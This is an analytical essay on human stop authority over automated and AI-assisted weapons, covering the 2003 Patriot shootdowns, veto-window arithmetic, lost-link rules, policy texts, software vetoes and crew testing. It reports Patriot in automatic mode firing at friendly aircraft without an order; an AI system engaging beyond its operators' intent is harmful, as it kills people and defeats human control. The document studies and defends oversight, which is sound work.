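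Eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, two Navy F/A-18 fighters were near Karbala in central Iraq, heading back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery mistook a fighter for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everybody "increasingly confident". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White.

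Hawley tells the end of the story differently. In his account, the system was showing a false ballistic missile track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," but he only wanted the batteries to prepare. They were still in automatic mode, however, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for a missile and found the F/A-18.

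The two accounts differ on whether anyone ordered the shot. Hawley's later account deserves more weight on that point because it explains the mechanism in much more detail and he had studied the inquiry documents for the Army. In Central Command's account, the two batteries and the command centre seemed to confirm one another but shared the same error.

In Hawley's account, the standby position prevented firing until an order to prepare accidentally removed that stop. Standby had become the crew's only safeguard, but the command that ended it still sounded routine. Anyone who improvises a stop this way also needs to change the wording of the commands, so that "ready" cannot mean "fire". A display reading "automatic: will fire when ready" might also have helped.

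The crew had one more chance to stop the attack after launch. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to end the engagement while the missiles were in flight and had not done so. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

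Neither account includes how long the decision took. But Iraq's Al Samoud missile took only three to four minutes from launch to impact, according to the MIT slides. A crew that believed it faced one would have had less time than that for detection, discussion and the interceptor's flight.

### What the inquiries blamed and changed

American Patriot units fired on 11 tracks during the campaign. Nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly aircraft. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) calculates the error rate as 18%. Defense Science Board (2005), a summary by the Pentagon's scientific advisers, puts the number of coalition flights at 41,000, so Patriot units mistakenly fired on about one flight in 20,000. Even this low rate per flight made a large share of the engagements wrong, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

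The board's advisers concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war. They called for more operator control, repairs to the electronic identification system, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. They also noted that friendly aircraft endangered Patriot crews, since an American pilot had fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

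The Army's own inquiry criticised the training more harshly, faulting its "rote drills" and calling Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that crews had become less skilled at tracking aircraft because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

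Hawley traces the problem further back, to the system's design and the crews' training. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Tests before the war had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not cover this. On this account, it would be unfair to put much of the blame on the operators.

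The fastest and bluntest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each engagement then needed the Air Force's specific permission, which in effect replaced a veto at the console with consent from higher command. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, and Hawley writes that the decision took Patriot out of the fight. It did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The restriction was still in force when he wrote in 2017.

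The Army later added oversight to its chain of decisions and used cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications. The British inquiry's reviewers asked for an identification check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure in the identification equipment. Both British recommendations look good, since either measure could have alerted the Tornado's crew to the fault.

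The deeper problem has been harder to fix. Hawley reported that training had not become much longer, that people still changed jobs before becoming proficient, and that similar mistakes kept occurring in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### One supervisor and sixty alerts

A veto works only if the supervisor is free when the alert comes. An invented example shows how quickly this stops being true.

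A base uses a supervised weapon against small drones. The weapon raises 60 alerts an hour at random times and fires 20 seconds after each one unless the supervisor stops it. The supervisor needs 45 seconds to examine an alert. Examining all 60 takes 45 minutes, so the supervisor is busy 75% of the time.

But random alerts bunch together, and an alert that arrives while the supervisor is busy has to wait. When every examination takes the same time, the mean wait is the busy share times the handling time, divided by twice the idle share:

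0.75 × 45 ÷ (2 × 0.25) = 67.5 seconds

The average alert therefore waits more than three times as long as the veto window. Examining an alert also takes longer than the window, so even an idle supervisor could not finish in time. The simplest remedy is for the weapon to stop its countdown as soon as the supervisor opens an alert. The outcome then depends on how many alerts the supervisor opens within 20 seconds.

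| Alerts per hour (illustrative) | Seconds to examine each | Supervisor busy | Mean wait | Opened within 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 37.5% | 13.5 seconds | 74% |
| 60 | 22.5 | 37.5% | 6.8 seconds | 87% |
| 60 | 45 | 75% | 67.5 seconds | 35% |
| 72 | 45 | 90% | 202.5 seconds | 15% |

At 60 alerts an hour, the weapon fires about 39 times an hour before the supervisor has looked at the alert. This assumes the supervisor takes every alert in turn, including those whose window to intervene has closed. If the supervisor skips the expired alerts, the share opened in time rises to 68%, but the weapon still fires about 19 times an hour at something nobody has examined.

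The last row is the most worrying because going from 60 alerts to 72 adds only a fifth to the workload but triples the wait. A supervisor who copes well in an exercise may therefore fail badly on a slightly busier day.

Real attacks are also more clustered than random alerts. If ten drones arrive together, the supervisor opens the first alert at once and the second 45 seconds later. By then the weapon has fired at the other nine, one of which could be a friendly drone returning home.

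Adding supervisors helps, and so does having software filter out obvious cases so that fewer alerts need a person. A force could also lengthen the window, but a drone 30 seconds away leaves little room for that. Cutting the examination time is the most tempting option and the riskiest, because an alert counts as opened in the table even if the supervisor did not examine it properly.

Too few alerts also cause trouble. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are poor at watching a system that nearly always works, and that when it fails they need time to work out what is happening before they can step in. Patriot crews fought nine missiles in 30 days, so a supervisor would have had nothing to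 veto for most of that time.

### When the link fails

A supervisor who is alert and free may still have no connection to the weapon. Terrain, distance or a fault can break the link, and an enemy can jam it. The designer has to choose in advance what the weapon will do when the link is lost.

If a weapon stops firing when it loses its link to the supervisor, an enemy can disarm it by jamming. If it keeps firing, the supervisor loses stop authority because a stop call can't reach the weapon. The right choice depends on how the weapon is used. A gun defending a ship against missiles may have to keep firing, while a weapon hunting for vehicles near a town should stop.

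A third option is permission to fire that expires unless the supervisor renews it, which the supervisor does every few minutes while the link works. With a ten-minute limit, an enemy who jams the link for 30 seconds doesn't stop the weapon, but a weapon that permanently loses contact stops firing within ten minutes.

Suppose civilian vehicles enter the weapon's area at random, on average once every two hours. If the weapon loses contact and carries on for two hours, there is a 63% chance that at least one vehicle arrives while nobody can intervene. If its permission lapses after ten minutes without contact, the chance is 8%. The same arithmetic applies to limits set in advance, so the length of the mission matters as much as the list of permitted targets.

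### What the rules require

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that the United States chose "judgment" because "control" might imply that a person must direct the weapon throughout. In the American view, people can exercise judgment beforehand, through design, testing and the decision to use the weapon.

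The directive also requires a weapon to terminate an engagement, or request more human input before continuing, if it cannot complete the engagement in line with its operators' intentions. The 2023 revision keeps this requirement. It helps when the weapon can detect that something has gone wrong, such as a target leaving the permitted area. It would not have protected the Tornado, because the Patriot system had a track that met all its criteria and no sign of a problem.

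The 2012 version covered lost communications only for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft or vehicles. If the link failed, the weapon could not go on to choose targets that no operator had selected. Autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks can skip the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need, provided that an operator supervises them and they do not target people.

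None of this sets a minimum veto window or a maximum number of alerts per supervisor. An earlier rule had the same gap. For about 20 years, air defence systems had to remain under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the term, and in Hawley's experience officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the console. The review of the directive that the White House ordered in 2026 would be an opportunity to add both limits.

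The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree that they should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. It concerns systems that malfunction, so it does not clearly cover one that works as designed but fires at the wrong aircraft.

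The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. On 4 September 2026, their expert group agreed on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026). The 128 states work by consensus, so the United States and Russia were part of the agreement. At a later preparatory meeting, the presiding ambassador said the group had agreed on these elements without deciding in advance what kind of instrument might follow (United Nations, 2026).

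The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, described such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify. The draft under discussion in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. That phrase combines "judgment", the American term, with "control", which the United States resisted. It could mean a veto on each shot in one setting and limits set before launch in another, so two states could both accept it and build very different weapons.

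In November, the treaty's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument, without committing them to a binding one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the way to a binding treaty "is still open". The United States and Russia had both argued that existing law was enough. For now, the history of Patriot offers designers of supervised weapons more guidance than any international text does.

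### Should a weapon fire without consent to each shot?

Missile defence is the most persuasive case for letting a weapon engage automatically. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it protected, and none caused damage or loss of life. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, though it conceded that the missiles were fairly slow. In a larger attack, most of the missiles could get through if a person had to approve every interception. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts automatic fire against such attacks and warns that operators can also interfere too much.

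Supporters also make a broader argument based on how armies already work. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) compare an autonomous system to a subordinate under "mission command", where a commander sets goals and limits and lets subordinates choose how to act. They argue that insisting on close control of every action amounts to micromanagement and gives up much of the military advantage. Mission command suits a battlefield where communication links often fail, because a good subordinate can carry on without new orders.

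The comparison is weakest on the ability that matters most for stopping an attack, which is recognising a situation the commander did not expect. A human subordinate can do this and hold fire, like the tank driver who finds civilians sheltering under a bridge. Patriot's software compared a track with a list of criteria, without any understanding of what commanders wanted. Mission command also depends on trust, which the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues cite ties to competence at the specific task. By that standard, Patriot could be trusted against ballistic missiles but not to tell them apart from aircraft.

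American diplomats made a better argument against relying on consent. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, they observed that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve a machine's recommendations exercises little judgement. The Tornado case may be an example. This shows that consent can involve little judgement, but not that removing the button would improve matters, because an operator who must press it can at least decline.

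Opponents want binding limits. Ahead of the November conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots warned of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability, and asked for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes prohibiting weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and restricting others. Missile defence systems could probably remain legal under that proposal, although aircraft carry people, and a system that can mistake an aircraft for a missile is not entirely predictable.

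Opponents can draw an argument from the Patriot record that is harder to answer than any of these. Supporters of supervised weapons usually offer the supervisor as the safeguard. Hawley, who spent decades trying to make that safeguard work, calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". He adds that with a poorly trained crew, the system is in practice fully automatic. If he is right, having a supervisor is not a good enough reason for a force to accept a weapon it would otherwise reject.

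This allows automatic fire when threats arrive too fast for a person to judge each one and few friendly forces or civilians are present. Safeguard would have met both conditions. Patriot in 2003 met the first for only a few minutes at a time and hardly ever met the second.

A force can respond by making automatic fire temporary. Patriot could have stayed in semi-automatic mode, switched to automatic only during an actual missile attack, and switched back by itself afterwards. Even if each of the nine missiles had required ten minutes of automatic mode, it would have been on for 90 minutes in 30 days, or about 0.2% of the time. This would need a dependable warning from a sensor other than the battery's own radar. If that radar could trigger the switch, the false track near Karbala would have turned on automatic fire just as the F/A-18 flew past.

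## Giving software the power to stop but not to fire

In automatic mode, the Patriot missile system could start an engagement that nobody had ordered. A force can instead let software halt or question an attack but never authorise one. The software then has much the same role in the targeting crew as a junior analyst who can call "abort". If it fails, it may delay a sound attack or fail to stop a wrong one, but it cannot start an attack on its own.

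This holds only if a person has to clear the attack again after the software stops it, just as after an "abort". Suppose software holds a missile because the camera has lost a car, then lets it launch when a car reappears. The software has treated this as the same car, which amounts to clearing the attack. If the software stops an attack after launch, it also has to send the weapon somewhere, so it should use only an abort point that the ground commander has already approved.

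| Veto | What it detects | What it cannot know | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-strike-list check | A listed site at or near the target | Sites that nobody has listed | Fielded, as a check that people act on |
| Geographic limit | A target outside the approved area | Who is inside the area | Fielded |
| Abort on a lost track | A break in tracking | Whether the crew was following the right person | Fielded in some missiles |
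| Emblem recognition | A red cross or similar sign | Whether the sign is genuine | Proposed |
| Detection of people | Human shapes near the target | Who is a civilian, and who is indoors | Demonstrated by a vendor |
| Language model arguing against the target | Gaps and contradictions in the file | Facts missing from its sources | Proposed |

### Lists, boundaries and lost tracks

Palantir's version of the no-strike-list check searches a circle around the proposed target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the check always includes the American no-strike list, and the customer can add other data. The customer also chooses the radius and the number of checks. Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*.

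The chance that a circle contains a listed site depends heavily on its radius. If sites are scattered at random, averaging one per square kilometre, a 200-metre circle contains at least one 12% of the time, and a 500-metre circle 54% of the time. A planner in a hurry has a reason to prefer the smaller circle, so somebody else should set the radius.

The check must also use the right coordinates. The hospital in Kunduz was on the no-strike list, but the coordinates the controller sent belonged to a different building and might well have passed the check. To catch the mistake reliably, software would have had to check where the gunship's camera was pointing just before the gunship fired.

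Checking a target against a no-strike list cannot identify a protected site that is missing from the list. The civilian-harm teams Hegseth cut by 90% had helped compile these lists, according to WYSU (2026), so the cuts also weakened the data that the software searches. Aid organisations supply some of the entries. In Syria, they emailed a form to the UN's humanitarian office, which passed the details to the warring parties without verifying them, according to Trusilo and Danks (2023).

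A geographic limit allows attacks only inside an approved area. The US Army's artillery software, AFATDS, compares each fire mission with the boundaries and no-fire areas that staff have drawn, and alerts the operator to any conflict. With Britain's Brimstone missile, the crew can set a box before launch, and the missile will accept targets only inside it. Neither system can detect whether a family has just driven into the area. Both also depend on accurate position data, and a Pentagon official warned Air & Space Forces Magazine that Chinese jamming and false navigation signals could send weapons into civilians. A limit that relied on the same signals would not detect the error.

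Brimstone's designers also made it destroy itself if it finds no target in its search box. A similar rule for a drone crew would block release whenever the software lost the vehicle it was following. This would help if the vehicle passed behind a building and a similar one came out. It would not have prevented the Kabul strike, because the strike cell kept track of the car but misjudged its driver. In a town, trees and awnings would also constantly interrupt the tracking, so the crew would need a quick way to re-identify the vehicle, such as by a dented door.

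### Emblems, people and arguments

Recognising an emblem is harder because the software has to interpret a picture. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that protected emblems seem to be missing from the data armed forces use to train targeting software. The Pentagon does not specifically require the software to recognise aid workers, whose convoys, armoured vehicles and guarded compounds can look military. The article proposes a pass/fail test that a system would fail by recommending a strike where a protected emblem was present.

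The test seems well worth having, but it would protect only people whose emblem the camera can see. In April 2024, Israel's army struck a World Central Kitchen aid convoy whose vehicles carried the charity's logo, and said its drone operators could not see the logos at night. Schools and family cars usually carry no emblem.

Software that detects people could protect more of them. Palantir's engineers have demonstrated a tool that marks civilians in images, including passersby, and prompts a user to confirm or reject each detection. In Kabul, a theory about the driver would not have influenced such software, but it too might have missed the barely visible child.

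False alarms build up quickly when software continuously checks for people. If it checks once a second and wrongly detects a person in 0.1% of checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten minutes is 45%, assuming independent errors. The designer can require several detections in a row, but a shadow that looks like a child in one frame will probably look like one in the next. Waiting for more frames also leaves less time to stop the attack.

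A language model could read the target's file and argue that the attack is a mistake. At Minab, it might have pointed out the age of the imagery and found the school's website. Some evidence suggests that such arguments help people who lack the facts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which models argued for opposing answers to questions about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. But those models could quote from the whole story, and a model reviewing a target in Iran would not have all the facts about the building.

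A model told to argue against every target will produce an objection to every target, so its objection is worth little unless it contains a fact that somebody can check. A force could let the model pause an attack only when it finds such a fact, for example a web page that lists a school at the target's address. The model should also search sources that the targeting software has not used, or it will repeat that software's errors.

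### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best evidence that a machine's intervention can save lives comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student F-16 pilot who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 G and fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor kept calling "Two recover" and knew the student would hit the ground in under four seconds. The jet then rolled upright, climbed and levelled off without the student's input.

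The software predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If a crash looks likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, starts a 5-G climb and then returns control. The F-22 has a cruder version, in which the pilot sets a minimum altitude in advance.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. That count is debatable. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counted one save in an F-22, while the Air Force Safety Center counted three. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot pulled up himself, so whether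 it was a save depends on what he would have done without the alert. Saves are much less doubtful when the pilot was unconscious.

The designers limited unnecessary interventions by ranking their aims. The system must first do no harm, then avoid interfering with the mission, and only then prevent collisions. Pilots can fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without setting it off. This is possible mainly because, as AFRL explains, the recovery starts "at the last instant". By then, a pilot who was flying low on purpose would normally have pulled up.

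Before the Air Force fielded the system, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. These tests are good evidence that the manoeuvre works once it starts, but they do not show how often the system starts it needlessly in ordinary service.

A veto on attacks could copy the ranking and the last-moment timing, but attacks differ from terrain avoidance in two ways. Mountains stay where the map shows them, while people move and can disguise themselves, and a barracks can become a school at the same coordinates. A commander may also badly want the strike, whereas a pilot never wants to hit the mountain.

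Waiting is also less useful with targets. As an aircraft nears the ground, the pilot either pulls up or does not, and that settles whether the software should act. But the database entry for the Minab school would have been just as wrong one second before launch as a week earlier. A veto based on old records should therefore act as early as possible, while one that checks for people has to keep working until the latest stop time. The order of priorities should also change, so that preventing a wrong attack ranks above avoiding interference when the target is a fixed building and no troops are waiting for the strike.

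### Relying on the veto, exploiting it and ignoring it

Crews may check less carefully because they expect the software to flag problems, as people in the chemical plant experiment did with a crewmate. They may also take the absence of a warning as approval, so the display should never say "clear". It could say "No match on the list dated 3 February, within 200 metres", which at least shows the reader how little the software has checked. People will eventually stop reading that too, so crews should record their own check before they see the software's result.

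Opponents can exploit a veto by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks or sending false reports of aid sites. Misusing an emblem is illegal, but that will not deter everyone. Just Security answers that the enemy's crimes do not remove the duty to protect civilians. This is right, but the commander must still decide what to do about a truck that may be full of shells. The emblem should trigger a pause and a closer look, without making the target immune. The law already requires something similar for a hospital that the enemy is using to fight, because an attacker must normally give a warning and reasonable time to comply.

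False reports are harder to handle. Trusilo and Danks propose giving aid organisations secure credentials and having software compare each report with satellite images, public photographs and intercepted calls. They concede that armed forces may still fear that the system creates a new way to plant false data. Aid organisations worry about sharing their locations, because some fighters deliberately attack aid workers and would want a list of where they are.

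Commanders may also switch off a veto that hinders them. David Deptula, a retired general who ran the air campaign early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules had made the United States miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He likes Palantir's tools but would not use them against an invasion fleet heading for Taiwan, or in a war with thousands of targets a day. He has a point about the fleet, but a list check on a warship at sea would find nothing and cause no delay. He would also not use the tools in attacks on China's lines of communication, but his case is weaker there because roads and railways run through towns.

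At Minab, people apparently ignored a correct warning from a machine. Unnamed sources told CNN that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence on some Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Both the old database, MIDB, and its planned replacement, MARS, contained such warnings (Straight Arrow News, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*).

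*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, and that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. If the sources are right, the problem was old intelligence, not false alarms, and heeding every warning would probably have delayed strikes on a large share of the targets. An accurate veto can therefore be as unwelcome as an unreliable one, and making it less sensitive would only hide the old records.

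CNN's account also complicates Bloomberg's report that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale information. Both reports could be true if commanders approved the targets despite the warnings and the people who later worked on the list saw only approved targets.

### Who may override the software

The right person to lift a machine's stop depends on the reason for it:

- **Lost track:** the pilot and sensor operator can lift the hold together once they have re-identified the vehicle.
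- **No-strike-list match or emblem:** a commander who could approve an attack on a protected site should decide, with a lawyer's advice. The planner who proposed the target should not be able to.
- **Out-of-date record:** somebody has to look at new evidence first.
- **Troops under attack:** the commander on the scene can override at once by giving the reason aloud, and others can review the decision later. Fighter pilots can likewise override Auto GCAS.

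Seniority alone is a weak safeguard. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) reports that a target could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval, and according to CNN, senior commanders bypassed the warnings. The rule should therefore require a fact that addresses the warning, such as "Imagery from 20 February shows a barracks", and not accept a reason like "expediency".

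Each override should also cover only one target, so that nobody can dismiss 300 warnings with one decision. If each warning takes half an hour, ten people could answer all 300 in 15 hours, which would be manageable before a planned campaign but impossible during an ambush.

The record of an override should contain the warning, the age of the data, the name of the person who lifted the stop, the time and the evidence. It should stay attached to the target, so that the lawyer and the crew launching the missile can see the software's warning and how somebody responded to it.

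A copy should go automatically to an office outside the chain of command. Cohen's sources said that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review of the Minab strike, and that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned in interviews. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. With an automatic copy, the outside office would already have the evidence, whatever the command decided to release. The same office should have to approve any request to switch the veto off.

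## Testing whether stop authority works

Override records show how commanders treat objections from software. To find out whether an analyst or sensor operator would object at all, a force has to test its crews, because wrong attacks are rare and unspoken doubts usually leave no record.

### How examiners grade crews now

US Air Force examiners grade Reaper pilots and sensor operators under the service's *MQ-9—Aircrew Evaluation Criteria* (2023), and controllers under its *Joint Terminal Attack Controller Standardization and Evaluation Program* (2023). In most areas, the possible grades are "Q" for qualified, "Q-" for minor faults and "U" for unsatisfactory.

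| What the examiner looks at | Reaper crew | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Crew coordination | A breakdown that endangers safety or ruins the mission earns a U | Attacking without the ground commander's clearance earns a U |
| Identifying the target | The sensor operator must identify its key features and the meaning of any activity | The controller must analyse its identity, location and possible collateral damage |
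| Aborting | A graded area only for take-off | Aborts must be clear and timely |
| Result of the attack | Firing outside the rules of engagement earns a U | Unwanted collateral damage earns a U |

A controller who lets a wrong attack kill civilians in the test should therefore fail, because a single U in any area fails the whole evaluation. The outcome is less certain for a Reaper crew that fires with clearance at a building the controller has wrongly confirmed, as the gunship crew did at Kunduz. The examiner could give a U for safety if someone allowed "a dangerous situation to develop" without acting or telling the others. But no area specifically covers failing to stop a wrong attack, so the result depends on how the examiner interprets the broader areas.

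The criteria for hitting targets are much more exact. A pilot must fire a missile within 15 seconds of the planned time to earn a Q, and a sensor operator who finds fewer than 60% of the targets gets a U. Examiners can credit a crew member who "investigated doubts and concerns" of others, but the U criteria for the same area don't include ignoring them.

The controller manual rightly counts an abort on the final attack run as a completed control, so a controller who calls one still gets credit for the run. But examiners must give a U for procedures that "failed to achieve mission accomplishment", and a nervous controller might think a cautious abort falls under that rule. The U.S. Air Force could remove the doubt by adding that refusing a wrong target accomplishes the mission.

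The evaluations in both manuals mainly test individuals, and neither manual's list of graded areas requires a scenario with a wrong target. Evaluations can be up to 18 months apart, and a controller could pass every one without ever having had a reason to stop an attack.

### Planting an error

A better test gives the crew an attack that it ought to stop. For example, a Reaper crew in a simulator might be about to destroy a farmhouse that the controller has described as a weapons store. The pilot and sensor operator see a quiet compound. Only the video analyst has a second camera view, which shows a boy walking behind the house, so nobody else has the evidence to stop the attack.

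The researchers then change the conditions:

- **Rank:** the analyst works with people of the same rank, or with a colonel who wants the strike.
- **Time:** the boy appears five minutes before release, or 40 seconds before.
- **Machine advice:** the software offers no opinion, or labels the house a confirmed weapons store.

These make eight combinations. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in the stop rate from 90% to 70%, the researchers would need about 124 planted errors to compare two ranks. They can use the same runs for all three comparisons, so 16 runs of each combination, or 128 in total, would be enough. That would still be too few to establish whether rank matters more when time is short.

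The main result is the share of wrong attacks that the crew stops before the latest stop time. An "abort" called too late to keep the missile from hitting the house counts as a missed stop. The researchers should also time each step from the boy's appearance to the pilot's response. Afterwards, they should ask everyone privately what they saw, to distinguish analysts who never noticed the boy from those who noticed him and kept quiet.

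Most test runs should contain a sound attack, because a crew that stopped every attack would otherwise get a perfect score. If a crew halts 12 of 240 sound attacks, its false stop rate is 5%, and the true rate probably lies between about 3% and 9%.

Sound attacks also keep the crew from expecting an error every time. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search crowded pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A test with errors in half the targets may therefore make a crew look much better than it is. However, adding sound attacks makes the test longer. With nine for each of the 128 planted errors and 20 minutes per run, it would take about 430 hours in the simulator. Using four for each error would halve that.

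The existing rules make it hard to use such a test as a formal controller evaluation. The examiner must explain the roles of any role-players beforehand, which could give away a role-player who is there to confirm the wrong house. Even for a "no-notice" evaluation, the examiner must notify the controller before the task begins. Planted errors therefore fit better into ordinary training, where crews know that errors may occur but not when. Keeping the results out of personnel files would also help, because an analyst who fears a bad mark may start calling "abort" at the slightest doubt.

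Anna Mysyshyn told Congress that tests of military AI should include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt the system, according to Military Times. At the same hearing, Joseph Chapa warned that small changes in the input can substantially change the output of statistical AI. Researchers should therefore repeat some runs with slightly altered data, such as a different camera angle, to see whether the software gives the same advice.

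### What 60 stops out of 60 would prove

Stopping all 60 planted errors in a test is an excellent result, but it doesn't show that crews never miss one. If crews miss a share *p* of such errors, the chance that they stop all 60 is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. With a true miss rate of 5%, they would still get a perfect score about 4.6% of the time.

When a test with *n* planted errors produces no misses, statisticians usually give the 95% upper limit on the miss rate. This is the rate *p* at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and *p* is roughly 3/*n*. For 60 errors the limit is about 5%, and showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 errors without a miss.

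| Planted errors | Upper limit with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

If a force tests its crews with ten errors in a yearly exercise and they catch all ten, it has shown only that they probably miss fewer than about a quarter of such errors.

These figures are valid only if the runs are independent. If six crews each face ten errors, the results are better evidence about those six crews than about the rest of the force. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per crew and *r* measures how alike one crew's results are. With an assumed *r* of 0.2, the 60 runs count as only about 21 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 13%. Testing 30 crews twice each would lower the limit to about 6% with the same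 number of runs.

The limit also applies only to errors like the planted ones. Crews that always stop when a child appears may still miss an out-of-date database entry, because nothing on their screens contradicts it. A force could test for that by putting false entries into a training copy of its target database and counting how many its reviewers find.

### When nobody calls a stop

A long record without stop calls may mean that the targeting is good or that nobody dares to speak. Suppose 1% of proposed attacks are wrong, and a good crew stops 90% of those while a timid crew stops 10%. Ignoring false stops, the chance of seeing no stops in 100 attacks is about 40% for the good crew and 90% for the timid one. A run of 100 attacks without a stop is therefore weak evidence either way.

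After 500 attacks the difference is clearer, with chances of 1% for the good crew and 61% for the timid one. But if only 0.1% of proposals are wrong, the chances are 64% and 95%, so even 500 attacks do little to distinguish the crews. Since nobody knows how many wrong attacks the planners proposed, nobody can tell from the record alone whether a crew is good or timid.

A crew that feels free to stop attacks will sometimes stop a sound one by mistake, so a unit that has stopped none of 500 attacks is worth investigating.

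### Recording doubts and near misses

A log that contains only stop calls leaves out most of what a force needs to know. If two units have no stops, the one with 40 answered questions is doing much better than the one with none. At Kunduz, a log of stop calls would have omitted the camera operator, who asked for more confirmation and got "Copy" in reply. A log of doubts would have recorded what he saw, when he said it, who answered and whether the answer addressed his point.

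Crews won't fill in a long form during an attack. The force can take the times from the chat and radio recordings, and the person who raised the doubt can add a sentence afterwards.

A near miss is a wrong attack that somebody stopped or that only luck prevented. Reviewers can learn much of what they would learn from a disaster, and people are usually more willing to talk because nobody died. Reviewers should establish how much time was left and who else could have seen the error. If an analyst stopped an attack on a clinic four seconds before the latest stop time, the crew did well, but the planners still need to find out why the clinic was on the target list.

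Reviewers should also check a random sample of attacks that nobody questioned, because missed stops are most likely to be among them. If they check 50 and find no missed stops, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of missed stops in that group is still about 6%.

Testing stop authority depends on finding out what happened on the ground. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths for 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), but that count left out people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. If the count leaves out a category of attack, nobody will check whether any of those attacks should have been stopped.

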